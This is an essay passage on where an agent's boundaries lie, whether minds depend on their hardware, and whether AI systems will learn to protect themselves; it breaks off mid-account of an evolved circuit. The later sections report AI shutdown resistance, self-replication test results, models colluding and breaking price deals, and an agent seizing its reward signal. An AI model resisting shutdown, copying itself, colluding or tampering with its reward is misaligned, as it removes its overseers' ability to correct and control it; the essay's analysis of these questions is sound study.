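*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of a system, and so not objective. It proposes classifying systems by how they process information from outside, and reserves agency for the highest of three classes. However, something can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger may be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Speed is still objective, because a simple rule converts one figure into the other.

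Abel and colleagues do not yet have such a rule. They say they offer neither an exact definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof of their claim. Their arguments show that rival frames exist, but not that the rivals are equally good. For example, the description "it wants the room at 20 degrees" fits a broken thermostat until someone turns its dial to 15 and nothing changes. Statistics or experiments might therefore eliminate some frames, and people who think researchers can discover boundaries have tried both.

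### Markov blankets

The best-known statistical proposal uses an idea that Pearl introduced in 1988. A variable's *Markov blanket* is a set of other variables which, once known, make all remaining variables useless for predicting it. In a network of arrows from causes to effects, the blanket contains the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the other parents of its children.

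Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. A shortened version has five nodes:

cat → movement → alarm → Gloria's call

power surge → alarm

A neighbour's cat can cause movement in the house. Movement sets off the alarm, but so can a power surge. Another neighbour, Gloria, telephones the owner if she hears the alarm. The blanket of "movement" consists of the cat (its parent), the alarm (its child) and the power surge (the alarm's other parent). Gloria's call is outside the blanket.

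The surge belongs in the blanket because learning about it changes the probability of movement even when the owner already knows that the alarm sounded. Suppose the cat is in the house, that it causes movement on half of such days, and that there is a surge on one day in five. The alarm sounds if there is movement, a surge or both, so it sounds on 60% of these days. When it sounds, the probability of movement is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If the owner learns that there was also a surge, the probability falls to 50%, because the surge would have set off the alarm anyway. If there was no surge, movement is certain. By contrast, once the owner knows whether the alarm sounded, Gloria's call doesn't change the probability of movement.

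The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to mark off living things. His free energy principle says that anything that keeps itself in existence must minimise a quantity called free energy in its exchanges with its environment. Roughly, this means that it avoids states that would be surprising for a thing of its kind, as a fish avoids being on land. The principle needs a division between the thing and its surroundings, and a blanket provides one. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket, then

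p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

So someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by also knowing the state of the inside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. These resemble the percepts and actions of a dualist model, except that their location is supposed to follow from the statistics.

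Friston wrote in 2013 that the surface of a cell may be a Markov blanket, but that a candle flame cannot have one because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy applied the idea to the mind, arguing that it begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about the body's movement, mainly in the spinal cord. On this view, the mind has to infer everything beyond that boundary, including the rest of the body.

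### Whether a blanket is a physical edge

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's followers have changed the meaning of "Markov blanket". They call the original idea a "Pearl blanket", a tool modellers use to identify which variables to consult. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. They think the second idea requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply, however successful the mathematics is.

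The alarm network illustrates their objection. The cat, the alarm and the power surge are the blanket of "movement", but they don't physically surround it. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose the house stays the same, but the modeller adds the signal that the motion sensor sends to the alarm, so that the arrows run from movement to signal to alarm. The blanket of "movement" is now just the cat and the signal, because the signal screens off both the alarm and the surge.

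A physical barrier may also fail to be a statistical one. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of osmosis, in which water passes through a membrane until the concentrations on both sides are equal, so the states of the two sides become correlated. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions the more general assumption that a system has a Markov blanket whenever its inside and outside affect each other only through a layer between them. Suppose a chemical signal crosses a cell membrane and leaves lasting changes on both sides, while the membrane returns to normal. Someone who knows only the membrane's present state could still learn something about the outside by examining the inside. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, since living things are never at equilibrium and are full of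 such traces.

Knowing the membrane's whole history could remove the leftover correlation. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes algorithms that look for Markov blankets in the paths that a system's parts take over time. These algorithms can in principle follow a moving boundary, but they still start from a set of measured variables that someone has to choose.

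Some published replies look for a middle position. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see a continuum between treating a blanket as a useful tool and treating it as a real thing. A modeller can move along it by adding features of the boundary, such as the self-production that maintains a cell's membrane. On this view, the statistics alone do not make the membrane a boundary, but together with biology they may. Kiefer and Hohwy reply from the realist side in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Two other commentaries go further than Bruineberg and colleagues. According to *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), Friston blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if everyone accepted them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) starts from the fact that anything that learns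 by acting must represent where it ends and the world begins, or it could not tell which events its own actions caused. It concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder".

Clark had given a different answer before this dispute, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He accepts that organisms have blankets but denies that any one of them is uniquely the boundary of the agent. He holds that which blanket matters depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Blankets nest inside one another. A liver cell has one, and so do the liver, the person, and each microbe in the person's gut. Friston's supporters also draw blankets in different places. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) mentions a creature in its niche and a cell among other cells, while *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) has a diagram with the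 blanket around a brain.

Clark also argues that Markov blankets move. A blind person with a cane receives evidence through its tip, and when they lose the cane, the boundary where they receive evidence moves back to the body. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly changes its shape, food and way of moving, so no single blanket lasts through its life. Clark proposes to identify an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary.

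This proposal moves the problem from boundaries to processes, because a researcher now has to say which series of blankets belongs to one agent. For the caterpillar, Clark can point to the genes that control the change. For a person and a notebook, he relies on how far the notebook has become part of the person's routines, which is a matter of degree. His account is therefore compatible with people discovering blankets but choosing which ones to call the agent's.

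### A test by intervention

Another way to find agents is to change the world and see what responds. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. They turn Dennett's idea that agents are moved by reasons into an experimental test.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

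right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

The mouse goes right. If the experimenter swaps the two probabilities for the cheese, a mouse that learns of the swap will go left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If the experimenter then makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so the experimenter can conclude that it wanted to be in a particular square only to get cheese.

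The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, for instance over many trials. This condition matters when Kenton and colleagues apply the test to simpler things: a rock that happens to block a pipe, a thermostat, and a policy that a program learned by reinforcement and no longer updates.

| System | Change | Does the system adapt by itself? | Does it adapt together with whatever produced it? |
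|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | The pipe becomes wider | No | No, if it rolled there, but yes, if a plumber picked it to fit |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room instead of warming it | No | Yes, if its designers know about the change |
| Trained policy | Its "left" and "right" buttons change places | No | Yes, if training includes the change |

If a thermostat's heater cooled the room instead, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known what the heater did. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a thermostat together with its creation process is an agent and a thermostat alone is not, and they say the same about most trained policies. The plumber example extends their reasoning and shows that almost anything made or chosen for a purpose passes the test if the period considered is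 long enough to include the making or choosing.

Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get their goals from whatever created them. But it also means two researchers can agree on every fact about a thermostat and still disagree about whether to include its factory. The one who includes the factory has found a larger agent that contains the thermostat.

Whether the trained policy adapts also depends on the period considered. If the buttons change places for a single press, no player can respond, because none has had a chance to notice. Over a hundred presses, a policy that takes its earlier results as input might start pressing the other button, although its stored rule is the same as before. Over a month, its developers might retrain it. Over the hundred presses, the policy counts as adapting if the experimenter compares early presses with late ones,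 but not if the experimenter compares the stored rule at the start and the end. Abel and colleagues describe this choice about adaptivity, which the researcher has to make because the experiment does not settle it.

The choice of variables also matters. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint, from which a workshop builds a thermometer whose reading is either correct or not. In a model with all three variables, the test identifies the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only the reading makes it the goal. None of these descriptions is wrong, and Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

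The boundary of an agent can vary with the level of detail, but some boundaries are still wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a "critic" that estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" that takes the action the critic rates highest. One diagram that seems reasonable shows only the critic as an agent, which wrongly implies that the system as a whole is not trying to influence its reward. The test avoids this mistake. It correctly identifies two agents with different goals when the variables are detailed, and one agent that pursues the reward when they are coarser.

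Kenton and colleagues prove that, for a given set of variables, the procedure finds the right decisions and goals under strong assumptions. For example, agents must maximise expected utility, and the experimenter must be able to change every mechanism in the model. If a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to correct, though someone who thinks of a team as one agent might not.

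*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises another arbitrary feature of the test. Kenton and colleagues add variables for the mechanisms, such as the mouse's rule for choosing and the slipperiness of the ice. A model with these variables can contain an agent while essentially the same model without them does not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves them out and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a continuous measure, which suits Dennett's view that agency comes in degrees. The modeller no longer has to decide whether to add mechanism variables, but still has to decide which ordinary variables to include.

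*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats such choices as part of the experiment. The observer specifies two interacting systems and records the boundary, the scale of observation and the period over which to look for effects, before intervening to measure how much each system affects the other. For both the thermostat and the thermometer, it seems most accurate to say that people choose what to vary and how long to wait, while the physical systems determine the result.

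### Systems that move their own boundaries

Adaptive systems make it harder to keep using the same boundary. Suppose Ann finds a remote control for the sprinkler. Ben no longer decides whether it is on, and Ann's two options become four. She now controls whether she gets wet, which was impossible in the original frame. That frame was correct until Ann made it wrong by finding the remote.

Sutton and Barto's rule puts whatever the agent cannot change at will outside the agent, so under this rule the sprinkler has moved from the environment towards the agent. Ann's boundary has not moved if it is drawn at her skin. Whether a system has moved its own boundary therefore depends on the rule used to draw it. But a rule that ignores the remote control will give worse predictions about who gets wet, so a researcher who cares about those predictions has a reason to change the rule.

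Memory can have the same effect. Suppose a software agent can save notes for itself, and a researcher records only the user's messages as its percepts. While the notes file is empty, the messages may be enough to predict the agent's replies. Later, the same message may get a different reply because of a note the agent wrote a week earlier. The original boundary then leaves out something needed to predict the replies. The researcher can fix the model by counting the notes as part of the agent or as another percept.

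*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* attaches each test result to a whole configuration: the model, the surrounding program with its memory and tools, the environment, and the person or institution that gives the agent its authority. If only developers can change the configuration, they know when a result no longer applies. But an agent that installs its own tools can make a result out of date without anyone noticing, so the boundary needs checking while the system runs.

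The intervention test has the same weakness, because it shows only how a system responds during the experiment. A policy that failed to adapt when its buttons changed places might pass if given a memory. Even without new tools, the result can depend on how long the experimenter observes the system. A bacterium, for example, adapts on more than one timescale.

### What would settle the question

If methods that share no assumptions agreed on where an agent's boundary is, that would be evidence that the boundary is found rather than chosen. For a bacterium, researchers could look for a Markov blanket in recordings of its chemistry, look for the network of processes that maintain one another, and change its surroundings to see what adapts. If all three methods identified the membrane as the boundary, and still did when researchers measured different chemicals or watched for longer, it would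 be hard to maintain that the membrane is just a convenient place to draw the line. The same methods might give three different answers for a person with a notebook or a software agent with tools. In that case, only some agents would have boundaries that people could discover.

Researchers could also compare two proposed boundaries by using each to predict, before an experiment, how the system would respond to changes that weren't used to draw either boundary, such as gaining a new tool or losing an old one. If one boundary gave the best predictions for every question they asked, they would have good reason to call it the real one. Clark expects the best boundary to vary with the question, so that a doctor and a designer of canes would rightly draw different lines around the same person.

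The philosophical claim also needs mathematics. Abel and colleagues would have to define a reference frame exactly and prove that reasonable frames give different answers about the same system. Their opponents would have to find something that is the same in all reasonable frames, just as observers who measure different speeds for a train can agree on whether it hit the buffers. Both sides would first have to say what makes a frame reasonable. If the standard is predictive success, as Dennett's stance suggests, experiments can help decide which frames qualify. If the standard depends on the purpose of the description, such as helping an engineer find which part to repair, no experiment on the system alone could show which purpose is right.

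## Whether a mind can be described apart from its hardware

Researchers who agree on where an agent ends can still disagree about whether it matters what the agent is made of. *Functionalism* is the view that something is a belief, a desire or a pain because of what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. Many functionalists also hold that these causes and effects form a computation. If they are right, any machine that runs the same computation has the same mind, whatever it is made of.

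### The case for substrate independence

A shopkeeper can add 17 and 25 with beads, a pencil or a calculator. All three methods carry out addition, and a description of the beads would leave that out. Similarly, a chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead will play the same game on a new laptop, and its owner can predict its moves without knowing anything about the chip.

Functionalists extend this to brains with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a device that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they and the person carry on as usual. The surgeons then replace the remaining neurons one by one, and the person talks, remembers and makes plans normally throughout. Anyone who thinks the mind has gone by the end has to say when it went. It seems arbitrary that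 replacing one particular neuron should make the difference, but if the mind faded slowly, the person kept sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers has used this reasoning to argue that a silicon brain organised like a human one would have the same experiences.

The argument assumes that a device can perform every important function of the neuron it replaces. Demski discusses a version he attributes to Clark Glymour and Zenon Pylyshyn. He asks how the device gets its power, whether it matches the neuron's metabolism, and whether it rewires itself as the neuron would have. He also asks what happens when the person falls ill. Medicine that helps neurons may do nothing for the devices, and a hospital scanner might damage them.

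The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive. Engineers separate a computer's program from the machine that runs it, but Seth argues that brains have no such clean division, because what a neuron does is closely tied to how it keeps itself alive. A device that reproduced both might have to be a living cell.

Functionalists can reply that the device need not copy everything, since nobody thinks a neuron's exact weight matters. The dispute is then about how much detail the device must keep. Coarse-grained functionalists think the pattern of signals is enough, while fine-grained functionalists think much of the underlying biology matters too. The thought experiment can't be used to settle this dispute, because its premise is that the device has kept whatever is important.

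Dennett, who had defended computational accounts of the mind for most of his career, moved some way towards the view that a mind depends on the fine details of its hardware. He compared a chip to a communist economy, in which every transistor gets power however useful it has been, and a brain to a capitalist one, in which neurons compete for energy by doing useful work. He suggested that this competition might be essential to intelligence. Demski found the suggestion baffling at first, because programmers have simulated competition for decades. He also doubts that neurons die merely because they are idle.

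### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023) objects to describing intelligence as a property of software at all. He calls the habit "computational dualism", because it puts software and hardware where Descartes put mind and body. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the machine that interprets it, and f₃ the environment that turns the machine's behaviour into a result. The result is

f₃(f₂(f₁))

Suppose a program, f₁, outputs 1 whenever a robot's charger is on the left. In one robot, a 1 turns the wheels left, and the robot recharges. In another, the motors are wired in reverse, so the robot drives away from the charger and its battery runs out. Both robots run the same program, so we can't say how well it performs without specifying the machine. Bennett concludes that objective claims about intelligence must be about the whole system, not about a policy that interacts with its environment through an interpreter.

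Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, compare the hardware in this picture to Descartes's pineal gland, because the hardware carries messages between the software and the world. They reply that software is a state of the hardware. A computer is a stack of layers, in which Python code depends on a program written in C, which depends on machine code and circuits. Each layer is a simplified part of what the layer below can do. An organism is also a stack of layers, such as organs and cells, but it adapts at every layer, whereas a learning program adapts only near the top. Bennett and colleagues think this helps explain why language models need so much more data and energy than people do to learn to solve a problem. That comparison leaves out the evolution that prepared the human brain to learn. It also concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show that a mind can't be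 built in the less efficient way.

A functionalist can accept the example of the two robots. The text of a program describes an agent incompletely, because it omits what the outputs do. But the program and its interpreter together, f₂(f₁), also carry out a computation, and engineers could build that combination from silicon, relays or something else. A robot with reversed motors behaves differently because it performs a different computation overall. Bennett's argument therefore shows that behaviour depends on the interpreter, but showing that behaviour depends on the interpreter's material would take a further argument.

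### How a reference machine can make AIXI dogmatic

Bennett and colleagues cite *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to support their claim that theories based on computational dualism are flawed. In that paper, Leike and Hutter proved that a bad enough choice of U, the universal machine that sets the weights in AIXI's formula, can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

Leike and Hutter begin with any computable policy, such as always going left. They add a hypothesis that matches AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent goes left, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. They call this "hell". They then choose a machine on which the new hypothesis has weight 1/2 and the ordinary mixture has weight ε/2, where ε is small.

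If ε is 0.01, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.005, or about 0.99 and 0.01 after dividing by their sum. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the ordinary mixture predicts an average reward of 0.2 for always going left.

| | Relative weight | Always going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell hypothesis | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.01 | 0.2 | At most 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.2 | At most 0.01 |

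AIXI goes left, even if going right would bring a reward of 1 every time. It never finds out, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts for an agent that goes left, so their relative weights never change. AIXI would try something else only if its expected reward for going left fell to about 0.01 or below.

Giving the agent a narrower set of hypotheses that leaves out the mixture itself does not avoid the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to that case by pairing each environment with a twin and giving the twin far more weight. The twin behaves identically while the agent follows the chosen policy, but punishes any departure from it.

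Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every policy is equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step, and reverses the agent's action at every step whose bit is 1. For an agent with one step to live, each program that rewards going left then has a partner of the same length that rewards going right, so the two actions are equally good.

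These results undermine Legg's measure of intelligence, which gives more weight to simpler environments, because how simple an environment is depends on the machine used to describe it. An AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when its intelligence is measured with another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score close to the maximum.

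Prediction depends much less on the choice of machine. When a predictor forecasts a fixed computable sequence, changing the machine changes the limit on its mistakes only by a constant, though the constant may be large. A predictor observes what happens next regardless of its forecast, so a mistaken expectation of harm cannot keep it from receiving the evidence.

U is part of the definition of AIXI's starting beliefs, not the hardware that runs AIXI. Two different chips that calculated the formula with the same U would choose the same actions, so the theorem does not prove that a mind depends on its hardware. It shows that a supposedly universal agent depends on an arbitrary choice of U, which weakens claims to have defined the most intelligent possible software. It gives no reason to think silicon makes worse choices than neurons. Bennett could answer that something physical has to determine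 the starting beliefs of any real agent. That is true, but the same beliefs could still be stored in different materials.

### Whether a fixed machine answers the objection

If everyone agreed on one reference machine, AIXI would have the highest possible intelligence score by that standard, and comparisons between agents would have definite answers. But the choice of machine is hard to justify. Leike and Hutter consider admitting a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other using a short translating program. But when ε is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. In the other direction, the upper bound on the translating program's length grows with the length of the policy's description, so this test would exclude machines with complicated dogmas more easily than those with simple ones. Someone also has to choose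 the standard machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate one another, but showed that his method does not produce one.

Another remedy is extra exploration, as in Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp. On average, its choices approach the best available ones whichever reference machine its designer picks. A serious drawback is that BayesExp has to try actions to which it assigns a very high probability of disaster. It can also fall into a trap with low rewards and still meet this standard of success, as long as it then does as well as possible inside the trap.

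Choosing a fixed physical machine answers more of Bennett's objection. If two navigation programs run on the same robot in the same building, the one that reaches the charger more often is better there, and we can see that without a theory of intelligence. The test can't support a claim that the winner would be better on every robot. A physical machine also doesn't stay fixed the way a mathematical one does. Its parts wear out and heat up, and some evolved circuits have depended on physical properties of their chips that the circuit diagrams left out.

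### An agent defined by what its body can do

Bennett's own theory starts from the states the world could be in and does not use the interpreter. *Why is anything conscious?* gives the definitions.

- A *program* is any set of states. "The light is red" is a program in this sense, made up of all the states in which the light is red.
- A *vocabulary* is the finite set of programs that a body can stably implement. It defines the body's abstraction layer, the level of detail at which it can register or do anything.
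- A *statement* is a combination of programs from the vocabulary that could all be true together, such as "the light is red and the robot has stopped". Its *completions* are all the statements that contain it, including itself.
- A *task* pairs some statements, the inputs, with the completions that count as correct outputs.
- A *policy* is itself a statement. It is correct if the completions it shares with the inputs are exactly the correct outputs.
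- The *weakness* of a policy is the number of its completions. A weak policy rules out little.

When several policies are correct, Bennett's rule is to choose the weakest, because it leaves the most possibilities open in situations the body has not met yet.

A small example shows what the body contributes. Two robots can both detect red and green lights. The first has a mechanism that can match its movement to the light, so that it is stopped at red and moving at green. The second has only a brake. Each has one correct experience to learn from, in which the light was red and it stopped.

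| | Robot with the matching mechanism | Robot with the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | red, green, match | red, green, stopped |
| Correct policies | "match", "red and match" | "stopped", "red and stopped" |
| Weakness of each | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Policy it chooses | "match" | "stopped" |
| What it does at green | Moves | Stops |

"Match" has a weakness of 3 because its completions are "match", "red and match" and "green and match". Both robots went through the same physical event and used the same learning rule, yet they act differently at the first green light. A description of the learning rule alone would not reveal this difference.

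Bennett's optimum holds only for a fixed abstraction layer. The weakest correct policy is best for a body with a given vocabulary, and a different vocabulary gives a different answer. He has replaced the choice of a reference machine with the choice of a body, which is some improvement because people can examine a body, while a theorist can pick any reference machine. But an observer still has to decide which of a robot's behaviours are stable enough to belong in its vocabulary, and someone who watched it for a day might list different behaviours from someone who watched it for a year.

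### The room-temperature argument

Sahil's argument against substrate independence concerns what thoughts are about, and Demski retells it as a story.

1. A person lies in bed and adjusts the blankets, the window and the thermostat to keep warm but not too warm. Their survival depends on staying within a certain range.
2. An alien superintelligence scans the person and the room down to the last molecule and runs a perfect simulation of both, without telling anyone.
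3. The alien computer also has to stay within a certain range of temperatures. If it overheats, the simulated person stops functioning.
4. The simulated person notices nothing and goes on adjusting the simulated thermostat.
5. Their thoughts about temperature now refer to the simulated room, so nothing they do to look after themselves cools the computer.

A human mind is closely tied to a human body at many levels. Copying the mind's computation to other hardware does not copy those ties, including the computation's connection to what keeps it running. Sahil describes this as a failure of integration. He concludes that the independence from hardware that makes computation such a powerful idea also makes it a poor tool for studying how living things take care of themselves.

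One reader objected that simulated temperature still matters to the simulated person. If the simulation is exact, the person's simulated cells will die when the simulated bedroom gets too cold. The person therefore has to worry about both the bedroom's temperature and the computer's, but knows only about the bedroom's. This correction narrows Sahil's conclusion without refuting it, since the computer can still overheat while the bedroom is comfortable.

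Demski argues that functionalists face a dilemma over whether to tell a simulated person that they are in a computer. A person who knows this will think and act differently from the original, so the simulation will no longer be a perfect copy. If nobody tells them, the copy stays perfect but can't look after its own hardware. Surgeons who replace a patient's neurons with devices face the same choice. They can claim that nothing has changed for the patient only if they keep the operation secret, because a patient who knows about the devices should stay away from magnets.

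The dilemma defeats the claim that a perfect copy keeps everything that matters, but most functionalists can give that claim up. They hold that the same computation can run on different substrates, and a computation can take new inputs. If someone told the original person that they were living inside a computer, they would react just as the simulated person does. The two people differ in what they are told and whether it is true of them. Philosophers had already accepted that what a thought refers to can depend on the thinker's surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that two people in the same internal state could mean different things by "water" if the rivers and lakes around them held different liquids. A functionalist can agree with Putnam that reference depends partly on the environment and still think that the computation in a person's head could run on any suitable machine.

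### How hard the repair would be

Demski thinks a little information would make the simulated person's concepts refer to the right things again. Their idea of brain temperature would split in two, one for the temperature of the simulated brain and one for that of the processor. They would use the first when asked how warm they would like the bedroom, and the second when asked about the room that houses the computer. They might even work out the truth from evidence if the simulation had flaws. Another reader went further and said that people who merely suspect they are in a simulation can already reason about who might be running it and try to be interesting enough to be kept.

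Sahil expects the repair to be hard, though he doesn't claim it's impossible. His reason is that knowing something matters is different from caring about it. His example is people who can't feel pain. Many die young, and he suggests that they understand injury well enough but lack the motive to keep avoiding it. Demski isn't sure the evidence supports this. Pain also carries information, so a person without it may not notice a burn. It would help to compare people who don't feel pain with people who feel it but don't mind it. If both groups checked themselves for injuries equally often and the second still came to more harm, the missing motive would be the more likely explanation.

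The two also disagree about whether engineers could supply the motive. Demski points out that a robot trained by reinforcement learning has one channel for observations and another for reward. Its designers could attach a penalty to overheating, and the robot would learn to avoid it. In comments on a dialogue that Demski wrote about their disagreement, Sahil replies that sensors can transmit information about causes but can't transmit care. Demski answers that the function of a reward channel is to shape what an agent cares about. Sahil's side has a better reply in the dialogue, where it argues that a sufficiently capable agent might take control of the reward signal and let the machine burn. But people can do something similar with drugs, so living bodies share this weakness.

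Sahil compares acquiring a new kind of care to acquiring the ability to see a new colour, which people hardly ever do. Demski replies that astronomers can study infrared light without new eyes because their instruments turn it into colours people already see, and that such translations have greatly expanded what people can study. In the same way, an AI system might protect its processor by treating a rising temperature as one more problem to solve for the sake of a goal it already has.

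An agent cannot learn from its own death, so any motive to avoid dying has to come from somewhere else. Animals inherited theirs from ancestors that survived. A language model was trained on many accounts of servers overheating and how people responded, which may provide the relevant knowledge without the urge to survive. Demski argues that knowledge can accomplish a lot. A heat-seeking missile steers well enough even though it never learns from hitting its own target, because the impact destroys it.

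### A forecast about self-protection

According to Demski's *What, if not agency?*, Sahil predicts from this argument that AI systems will be slow to become good at protecting themselves, even as their other abilities improve. They can already resist being shut down in some situations, but Sahil expects this to remain a kind of acting. An otherwise superintelligent system might know what it had to do to survive and still fail to do it, like a person who knows they should see a dentist but never books the appointment.

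The forecast is hard to test because it has no date. Demski says the delay could last months, years or decades. One reader asked what would convince Sahil that he was wrong. They mentioned the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and worried that Sahil's side would always say the people who cared about the system were doing the real work. Someone who replied admitted a similar worry, that a fully independent AI system would have to replace the whole global economy, since anything less would still depend on people. By that standard no person can protect themselves either, since everyone depends on farmers and doctors.

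A fairer test would compare an agent's self-protection with its other abilities. Researchers could ask an agent to manage two servers with similar faults, tell it truthfully that it runs on one of them, and see which it looks after better when it can't fully attend to both. If it neglected its own server, or knew about a fault there and did nothing, that would support Sahil's view. If it looked after its own server at least as well as the other once it learned which was which, without delay, that would support Demski's claim that references are easy to repair.

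Poor self-protection would not by itself confirm Sahil's explanation. Another reader argued that language models accept shutdown because they pursue mostly short-term aims, and an agent needs a long-term goal before survival becomes useful to it. This explanation implies that self-protection will improve as agents take on longer projects, while Sahil's implies that it will lag behind.

Vending-Bench 2, also proposed in the discussion, is a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent must manage stock, prices, daily fees, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI describes the best models' scores as a small fraction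 of that.

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a later version in which three models ran competing machines on one street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude's balance is about 18% of the human estimate, but the two are not directly comparable because the estimate is for a business without these rivals.

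Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can stay coherent over a long period, which is probably necessary for effective self-protection. But the agent only has to keep a business running, and if the business fails, the computer that runs the agent is unharmed. A model could earn $63,000 and still ignore its own hardware, as Sahil predicts, and a model could lose money because it haggles badly. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes how the company moved on to real cafes, shops and radio stations, and how it can turn their records into further tests. These give agents more of the world to deal with, but an agent's survival still doesn't depend on its shop's. The result would bear more directly on the forecast if the business had to pay for the agent's computing.

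The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, which is closer to self-protection. Its *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tested five models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Given ten attempts at each task, it scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. The institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. Models have become much more capable since then, so these figures don't show what the newest can do.

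The rise from 5% to 60% is evidence against any version of the forecast in which the skills needed for self-protection hardly improve. Sahil can reply that the institute gave the models these tasks, so their scores show what they can do when asked, not what they care about. The lack of spontaneous attempts fits his view, but short-term aims or training that discourages such behaviour could also explain it. The models' trouble with lasting copies is the result closest to his prediction, though human engineers also find it hard to keep a system running for weeks.

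Replication also raises a problem for the comparison with a person in bed. A person has to keep their one body at the right temperature, but a program with copies on ten computers can let one overheat and keep running on the other nine. Whether this counts as looking after itself depends on whether "itself" is the program or the machine, and a functionalist and Sahil would answer differently. But if software can survive by moving to another machine, it may never need the close attachment to one substrate that Sahil expects to be so hard to build.

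## What adaptive systems have done to the boundaries drawn around them

Software can move between machines because engineers make them alike in the ways that matter to a programmer. They design chips so that the transistors act as switches, and the programmer can ignore everything else about the silicon. This works as long as everyone keeps to the design. In several experiments and accidents, a search for whatever worked went outside the design and crossed a boundary that people had assumed. These cases bear on Sahil's claim that dualist habits do more harm as matter becomes more responsive.

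### A circuit that used more than its wires

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Adrian Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic units called cells, each wired to its four neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner. A string of 1,800 bits set what the 100 cells computed and where they sent their results.

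The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a timing component, but Thompson supplied neither. Many people thought the task impossible because a cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, and the tones' periods are about 100,000 times longer.

The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how much its average output differed between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and the computer made the other 49 by combining and mutating strings that had scored well. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100 the last occasional errors had gone, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two or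 three weeks.

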